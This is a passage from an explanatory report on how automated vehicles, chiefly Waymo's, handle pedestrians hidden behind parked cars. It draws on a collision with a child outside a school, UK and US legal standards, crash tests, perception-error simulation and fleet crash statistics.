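This gives Waymo a better argument than the one it published. A careful driver who had slowed to 15 mph, the limit in the zone the car had just left, would have hit the girl at about 10 mph, harder than the Waymo did. A human could have done better than the Waymo only by driving at less than 14 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymos obey the speed limit, unlike many humans in a school zone, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed.

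Waymo can add that NIEON is already a demanding standard. Kusano (2023), in the Waymo paper *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, points out that no real driver can match it, because everybody sometimes looks away from the road. According to the paper, NIEON is also only one part of Waymo's safety case, which separately assesses "drivership", meaning whether the car drives as a good citizen of the road should. Drivership seems to include choosing a suitable speed outside a school. But Waymo's post about the collision doesn't mention drivership, and outsiders can't check what the company required of its cars on this street.

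The table also supports Koopman's best reply, which is that the automated car responded faster and could have been driving more slowly as well. Slowing by one mile per hour would have been enough, and it would have added less than a second over the last 100 m before the gap. A developer that advertises its car's quick reactions has little reason to offset them by having it drive faster than a careful person would.

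This reply relies partly on hindsight, because 16 mph was enough only by luck. If the girl had emerged when the car was a metre closer, it would have hit her at that speed too. By the formula for passing parked cars, a car travelling at 17 mph with a 0.3-second reaction time can be sure of avoiding a child running at 10 km/h only if it keeps about 2.3 m from the vehicles beside it. The safe speed falls quickly at smaller gaps. The NTSB does not give the gap on 24th Street. A rule that reliably protected children beside most such queues would slow the car by much more than 1 mph.

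Both sides can therefore be right about the facts. The Waymo probably braked better from 17 mph than an attentive human would have, and it was probably going too fast to be passing a line of stopped vehicles outside a school at drop-off time. The speed matters more for preventing future collisions, because slowing down adds little delay and the conditions are easy to recognise from a map, the time and the traffic.

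### The careful and competent driver in UK law

Koopman's phrase is close to a legal standard in Britain. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a person drives without due care if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. The court considers circumstances the driver knew about or could be expected to be aware of, such as a school, the time of day and a line of waiting cars. It therefore looks at how the driver approached the hazard as well as how they braked, much as Koopman wants.

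The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same idea to machines by requiring the government to issue a statement of safety principles, framed so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

The two Acts apply the standard in different ways. A careless-driving case is about one person's driving on one occasion, while the 2024 Act is about the level of safety that authorised vehicles achieve. A fleet could be safer than careful drivers overall and still drive too fast past schools. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) reports that a 2026 insurance-industry study found that Waymo's cars crash much less often than human drivers, but that doesn't settle whether this particular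 car was going too fast. Koopman thinks the public will want the comparison made crash by crash.

Neither Act applies in California, but two of the English civil cases described earlier suggest how a court might treat a similar street. The court in *Paramasivan v Wicks* expected the driver to go about 15 mph with a group of children in sight, while the driver in *MW v Wilkinson* was not liable at up to 20 mph. The Waymo's speed of 17 mph was between these two speeds, and the outcome would probably depend on how many children were visible as it approached.

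If the court settled on 15 mph, the result would be awkward for both sides. The Waymo was going 2 mph faster than that, and at 15 mph it would have stopped in time. But a careful human driving at 15 mph would have hit the girl at 10 mph, harder than the Waymo did.

A machine's faster response could perhaps justify a higher speed at the same risk. The table gives some support for this, since the automated car can stop in time from 16 mph, while a human driver would have to be going about 13 mph. But the automated car did not stop in time from 17 mph, so its faster response did not fully make up for its speed. Other people on the street also can't tell that a car reacts quickly, and may judge it by its speed as they would any other car.

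### NHTSA's question about appropriate caution

NHTSA opened its investigation to find out whether the Waymo "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was close to the school during drop-off hours and children were present. That includes how it drove before the girl emerged, so a comparison that starts when she emerged is not enough to answer the question.

The investigation also covers how Waymo intends its system to behave in school zones "and neighboring areas". The neighboring areas matter because the collision happened about 12 m past the end of the 15 mph zone. A car that speeds up where the zone ends may still be beside the same queue of parents. Even a car that obeys the posted limit may need to drive more slowly.

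This is a defect investigation, so it concerns the design of the whole fleet, which NHTSA estimates at 3,067 vehicles. The agency asked Waymo how it identifies and maps school zones and determines the speed limit in them, how often each vehicle has driven through one, and how the cars detect children and groups of children. It also asked for video of the 30 seconds before each collision, along with the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. A car travelling at a steady 17 mph covers about 230 m in 30 seconds, so the video would include the whole approach to the queue. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

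## What tests, simulations and road data can show

NHTSA's questions about school zones concern Waymo's whole fleet, so Waymo cannot answer them by describing one collision. To show that its cars are safe around hidden pedestrians, a developer needs evidence from many situations, including the great majority in which nobody steps out. Developers usually organise this evidence in a safety case.

### The claims a safety case has to support

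A safety case starts with an overall claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Waymo's overall claim is that its system poses no unreasonable risk. The company divides up the possible hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and assesses the evidence before it puts cars on the road.

The part about hidden people might claim that cars passing occluders in a given city will injure pedestrians less often than a stated limit. That depends on at least five smaller claims:

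1. The software correctly marks the space that its sensors cannot observe.
2. The planner's assumed limits on speed and direction cover nearly everyone likely to emerge there.
3. The car approaches at a speed that suits those limits.
4. When somebody emerges, the car detects them and brakes as quickly as the planner assumed.
5. The collisions that remain are rare enough to meet the limit.

Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others. For example, a car may brake within 0.3 seconds of a child coming into view, which supports the fourth claim, but still approach every parked van too fast.

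### A child dummy behind parked cars

Track tests mostly address the fourth claim. In one test by Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, a child dummy comes out from behind parked cars at 5 km/h. The testers time the dummy so that the middle of the bumper would hit it if the car did not brake. Under the protocol used before 2026, testers raised the car's speed in steps to 60 km/h, and at the higher speeds a car could earn points just for slowing down before it hit the dummy.

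The American equivalent is part of Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, NHTSA's rule requiring automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians, on new light vehicles. Its obstructed test also uses a child dummy moving at 5 km/h. The car approaches at up to 50 km/h and fails if it touches the dummy. NHTSA corrected an error in this scenario in November 2024 (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

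When a child walks out from behind parked cars in a test, the difficulty depends on small details such as which part of the bumper the child would meet. Suppose the parked cars are 1 m from the side of a test car that is 1.8 m wide. A child who would meet the middle of the bumper walks 1.9 m after coming into view, but one who would meet the near corner walks only 1 m. At the same walking speed, the car has about half as much time to react and brake in the second case.

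| Child's speed | Where the car would hit the child | Highest speed from which it stops in time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h | Middle of bumper | 54 km/h |
| 5 km/h | Near corner | 21 km/h |
| 10 km/h | Middle of bumper | 19 km/h |
| 10 km/h | Near corner | 3 km/h |

A car can pass the test with the slow dummy and a central impact at 50 km/h just by braking quickly, but the same car would hit a running child at any speed much above 19 km/h.

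The tests also don't measure whether a vehicle slows down beforehand, because the testers set the approach speed. That makes sense for emergency braking in an ordinary car, where a human chooses the speed and the system steps in only at the last moment. But an automated driving system chooses its own speed, so a robotaxi that always passes parked cars at 50 km/h could do as well on these tests as one that slows to 20 km/h.

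A better test for an automated car would let it drive up to the parked cars by itself and record how fast it arrives. Testers would vary the gap and the dummy's speed, and leave the dummy out of many runs so that a car could not pass by braking for every parked vehicle. They could also add a school sign or a queue of cars to some runs. But a test track is an unusual place, and slowing down there would not prove that the system slows down outside a real school.

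### The American rule's uncertain deadline

The American rule, which dates from May 2024, requires cars to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and to brake for them at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. It does not yet bind carmakers. NHTSA estimated that the whole rule, which also covers braking for other vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year. An industry group challenged it in court in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month.

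On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which the systems struggled at high speeds and in low light. The 2029 deadline stands for now because the agency has issued only a notice of proposed rulemaking, as FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years* explains, although the title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound final.

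Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. Its statement, quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026), described the proposal as confusing because the same department is speeding up approval of automated vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. The test results don't apply directly to robotaxis, which usually have more sensors than family cars. But if ordinary cars still struggle to brake for pedestrians in the dark, a developer can't assume the fourth claim holds without testing it.

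### Simulating what the sensors get wrong

In a simulator, the automated system can set its own speed, and engineers always know who is hidden behind a van. They can also run the same street thousands of times. Simulating the sensing takes the most computation, because it requires generating realistic camera images and lidar returns and then running the real detector on them.

A perception error model avoids this by imitating only the detector's output. It takes the true scene $W$ and returns the scene as the system would perceive it:

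$$\hat{W} = W + E$$

Here $E$ is the error, such as a missing pedestrian, a misplaced box or two cars merged into one. The planner responds to $\hat{W}$, and the simulator computes what happens in $W$.

The errors have to depend on the right things: the object's position relative to the sensors, its type and size, how much of it is occluded, and what happened in the previous frames. The last of these has a large effect. With the 27% miss rate from the KITTI tests, a simulator that draws each miss independently will lose a largely occluded pedestrian for five frames in a row only 0.1% of the time. If each miss instead has a 90% chance of leading to another, the figure is

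$$0.27 \times 0.9^4 \approx 18\%$$

At ten frames a second, five frames last half a second, and a car at 30 km/h travels about 4 m in that time. The two simulators would have the same average miss rate but very different collision rates.

Engineers have fitted models of perception error to the nuScenes recordings, with separate error patterns for different areas around the car and different levels of occlusion. They used hidden Markov models, in which the detector switches between unobserved states, such as tracking an object well or losing it, and tends to stay in each for a while. Researchers have also used error models to search for the most harmful perception errors. Detections with some of these errors score well on standard measures but still cause the planner to crash the vehicle, so a detector with higher average precision is not necessarily safer.

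An error model can reproduce only the kinds of error in its data. Complete occlusion is easy to simulate, because the detector finds nothing. It is harder to simulate the half-second in which a child's arm, then head, then body comes out from behind a van, because few recordings contain it. Whenever the developer changes the detector, somebody has to check that the error model still matches it.

### Searching for the worst hidden vehicle

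Simulated scenes usually contain the hazards that an engineer thought of. Tan and colleagues use a search to find hidden vehicles that nobody placed there on purpose. In the eight recorded scenes described earlier, the method worked like this:

1. Sample possible positions, headings and speeds for a vehicle in the hidden area.
2. Trace each one backwards through the recording. Keep it only if it has at least one past path that stayed on the road, out of sight and within a vehicle's physical limits.
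3. Send the remaining vehicles forward along various legal paths, and keep those that would hit the automated car on its current plan.
4. For each of these, search for the car's best response. Any response without a collision beats any response with one, and the rest depends on comfort and progress towards the destination.
5. Pick the hidden vehicle that leaves the car with the lowest best score.
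6. Make the car's response its new plan and repeat, until the search finds nothing worse.

In the six scenes where the search found a vehicle on a collision course, the car's best response avoided the collision but lost some comfort or progress. A tester who looked only at the original plan would have counted all six scenes as failures. The best responses scored between 84.7 and 96.3, with an average of 91.2, compared with 100 for an undisturbed drive.

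Calling these cases "avoidable" may overstate what a real car could do. As Tan and colleagues describe it, the search chooses the car's response to a hidden vehicle whose path is already fixed, and they do not mention delaying that response until the vehicle comes into view. A real car would have less time because it would have to detect the vehicle first. The search also considers only legal paths, so it leaves out drivers who run red lights.

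Eight scenes are too few to generalise from. Even if the search had been perfect, finding no unavoidable collision in eight randomly chosen scenes would be consistent with up to 31% of such scenes containing one. The scenes also differed. Remembering earlier frames ruled out 5% of the possible hidden road users in one scene and 35% in another.

Such a search is useful to developers mainly because it can move a scenario from "unknown" to "known" in the terms of ISO 21448. Each unavoidable collision becomes a test that later versions of the software must pass. But the number of failures found depends on how much computation went into the search, so it can't show how often they would happen on the road.

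### How often driverless cars hit pedestrians

Road data can show how often people get hurt. Two analyses compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities, and both leave out freeways.

Teoh and colleagues, whose work IIHS supported, used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, but excluded crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report to the police. They found 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo analyses the same kind of reports over a longer period but counts injuries.

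| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Comparison group | All drivers in the surrounding urban areas | All drivers, weighted towards the districts where Waymo drives |
| Correction for crashes that drivers don't report | None, but minor Waymo crashes left out | Assumes 32% of injury crashes go unreported |
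| Pedestrian crashes | 1 | 7, all with injuries |
| Expected at the human rate | About 4 | 93 |
| Difference | 76% lower | 93% lower |

The single pedestrian crash in the first analysis is almost no evidence by itself. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's pedestrian crash rate runs from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate would predict, and that result is equally uncertain.

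Waymo's larger sample is much more informative, but the two comparison groups have surprisingly different crash rates. Waymo's benchmark is 0.34 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, about four times the 0.08 pedestrian crashes per million miles that Teoh and colleagues found for human drivers. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of the gap. Waymo also drives a lot in dense districts, whereas the San Francisco area in Teoh and colleagues' analysis includes Oakland and other places across the bay.

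The lower benchmark implies about 23 pedestrian crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's seven would still be 69% fewer, although the comparison is rough because the cities and years differ and the 23 would include some crashes without injuries. Waymo's better record with pedestrians is therefore hard to explain away, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the comparison used.

Both analyses compare Waymo with average drivers, not careful ones, and neither adjusts for the time of day. Teoh and colleagues also warn that their judgments about which crashes people would report are subjective, and that the results may not apply to other companies or to places where Waymo has not driven.

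### Why a crash rate does not isolate occlusion

Waymo argues that its crash record already shows how its cars handle hidden pedestrians. It says its cars drive so much that they regularly encounter pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind parked cars, and that its crash rates would not be so low if the cars couldn't cope.

Seven injury crashes in 271.3 million miles is about one per 39 million miles. Even if all seven involved a hidden pedestrian, which the published totals do not show, such injuries have been rare per mile driven. The Santa Monica collision should be among the seven, since the girl reported minor injuries.

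But a low total can hide a weakness. Suppose that all seven crashes involved hidden pedestrians, and that human drivers would have had seven such crashes among their 93. Waymo would then be no better than people at avoiding them, and its whole 93% advantage would come from not being drunk, distracted or careless when a pedestrian is in plain view. If human drivers would instead have had 40 such crashes among the 93, the overall figure would be the same, but Waymo's advantage with hidden pedestrians would be about 83%.

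To separate them, researchers would need to know how many of the human crashes involved a blocked view. Waymo notes that the public data give little detail about each human crash.

The more basic problem is that nobody counts encounters with occlusion, and miles are a poor substitute. A mile on a wide suburban road may include no occluders, while a mile in a city centre may include a hundred. Two fleets with the same injuries per mile could therefore differ tenfold in their risk each time they pass a parked van. Ideally, injuries would be divided by the number of times a car passed a hidden person who was about to step out, but a fleet's recordings leave out anyone who stayed hidden.

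Companies could still publish, from their own recordings, how often a car passed a large occluder close to its path and how often a pedestrian first came into view less than, say, two seconds from a collision. For the pedestrian cases, they could also report the car's speed at that moment and what happened next. Low speeds in most of these cases would be direct evidence of caution before the pedestrian appeared, which neither crash totals nor track tests provide.

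### Three collisions and eleven disengagements

Individual reports show what kinds of occlusion actually cause trouble. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* lists three collisions that Waymo reported to NHTSA, all at junctions:

| Date and place | What blocked the view | What the Waymo collided with |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023, San Francisco | A city bus | A passenger car |
| February 2024, San Francisco | A delivery truck | A cyclist |
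| April 2024, Phoenix | An SUV stopped in the next lane | A vehicle turning left across its path |

The reports mention only minor injuries and do not assign blame. The paper infers that the situations were hard for everyone, because the human drivers didn't avoid the collisions either. That inference is fair, but a slower approach might still have prevented the collisions.

In all three of these collisions, a large vehicle at a junction hid other traffic. Standard track tests reproduce a different case, a pedestrian emerging from between parked cars, so a developer that prepared only for those tests would have missed this pattern. The three collisions are examples selected for illustration rather than a full count, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

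A disengagement occurs when a test car's automated system stops driving and the human on board takes over. The same paper cites Apple's 2023 report to California's motor vehicle department, which listed 11 disengagements that happened because the "test vehicle sensor field of view was obstructed". Such reports are valuable because they record occlusion even when there is no crash.

Disengagement reports are hard to interpret. A cause recorded as "obstructed" could mean a lorry in the way or mud on a lens. The number of disengagements also depends on how readily the human takes over, and it includes only the cases somebody noticed. A system that treats unknown space as free may never hand over control at a blind corner, and its report would then look better than that of a more careful system.

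### Combining the evidence

Each source lacks something that another can supply.

| Evidence | Who chooses the car's speed | Do the investigators know who was hidden? | Does it give a real-world rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track test | The testers | Yes | No |
| Simulation | The automated system | Yes | Only with frequencies taken from the road |
| Fleet crash totals | The automated system | Only if the person emerges | Yes, but per mile |
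| Crash and disengagement reports | The automated system, until a human takes over | Sometimes | No |

A developer can use road recordings to estimate how often somebody emerges, and simulation to estimate how often the car would then hit them. Suppose, with invented figures, that somebody steps out once in 100,000 passes and that the simulated car hits them 4% of the time. The estimated risk is

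$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 0.04 = 4 \times 10^{-7}$$

or four collisions in ten million passes. Track tests can confirm that the real car brakes as hard and as early as the simulated one.

The developer can then check the estimate against the fleet's crash record. If cars pass two such places per mile, they make about 543 million passes in 271.3 million miles, and the estimate implies about 217 collisions. The record contains seven pedestrian injury crashes, so the developer would have to conclude that at least one of the figures was badly wrong, unless nearly all the collisions were too gentle to hurt anyone. This check can expose large errors, but it cannot show that the estimate is right for one street, because an error outside schools would be too small to notice in a citywide total.

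### Driving less where the evidence is thin

When a developer lacks evidence that its cars are safe on certain streets or at certain hours, it can keep them from driving in those conditions or limit their speed. These restrictions narrow the claim in its safety case to one the evidence supports.

Companies already limit when their cars operate because of other hazards. Tesla recently extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Asked why the cars couldn't run later, Elon Musk said the company was working on not hitting pets that are hard to see at night. Developers could reduce the risk from occlusion in the same way, by avoiding narrow streets full of parked cars, or school entrances at the start and end of the day. An hour's restriction on each of 190 school days would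 cover only about 2% of the hours in a year.

Restricting where autonomous cars drive has drawbacks. A car that avoids one street has to use another, and a passenger dropped further from a school has to walk, perhaps across a busy road. The fleet also gathers no data in the restricted places, so they stay untested. A company can send cars there with a human supervisor, but a van that blocks the car's view can block the supervisor's view too.

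A crash record also applies only to the conditions in which the cars were driven. Matthew Raifman, who studies automated vehicles at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Los Angeles Times that they are likely safer than human drivers in most conditions, but only "within the context of where the AVs are allowed to operate today". When a company extends its hours or adds a district, it needs new evidence that covers those hours or streets. In California, the state decides where robotaxis may expand, and San Diego's council voted in 2026 to ask for a say in when and how they operate. A city is well placed to know which streets have blind spots and when children are likely to be outside.

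Lower speeds are often a better remedy than a ban because they change what the developer has to prove. A company would need about three million passes of a school queue without a collision to be 95% confident that its cars hit a child less than once in a million passes. A fleet that passes such queues 500 times a school day would take more than 30 years to make that many passes.

If the cars instead pass slowly enough to stop for any child running at up to 10 km/h, the company no longer needs to know how often children emerge. In the earlier calculations, a gap of 2 m and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds allowed a speed of 21 km/h. Whether the cars can stop in time then depends on the gap, the reaction time, the braking and the child's assumed top speed. The company can check the first three on a test track in a few days, and the last against measurements of running children.
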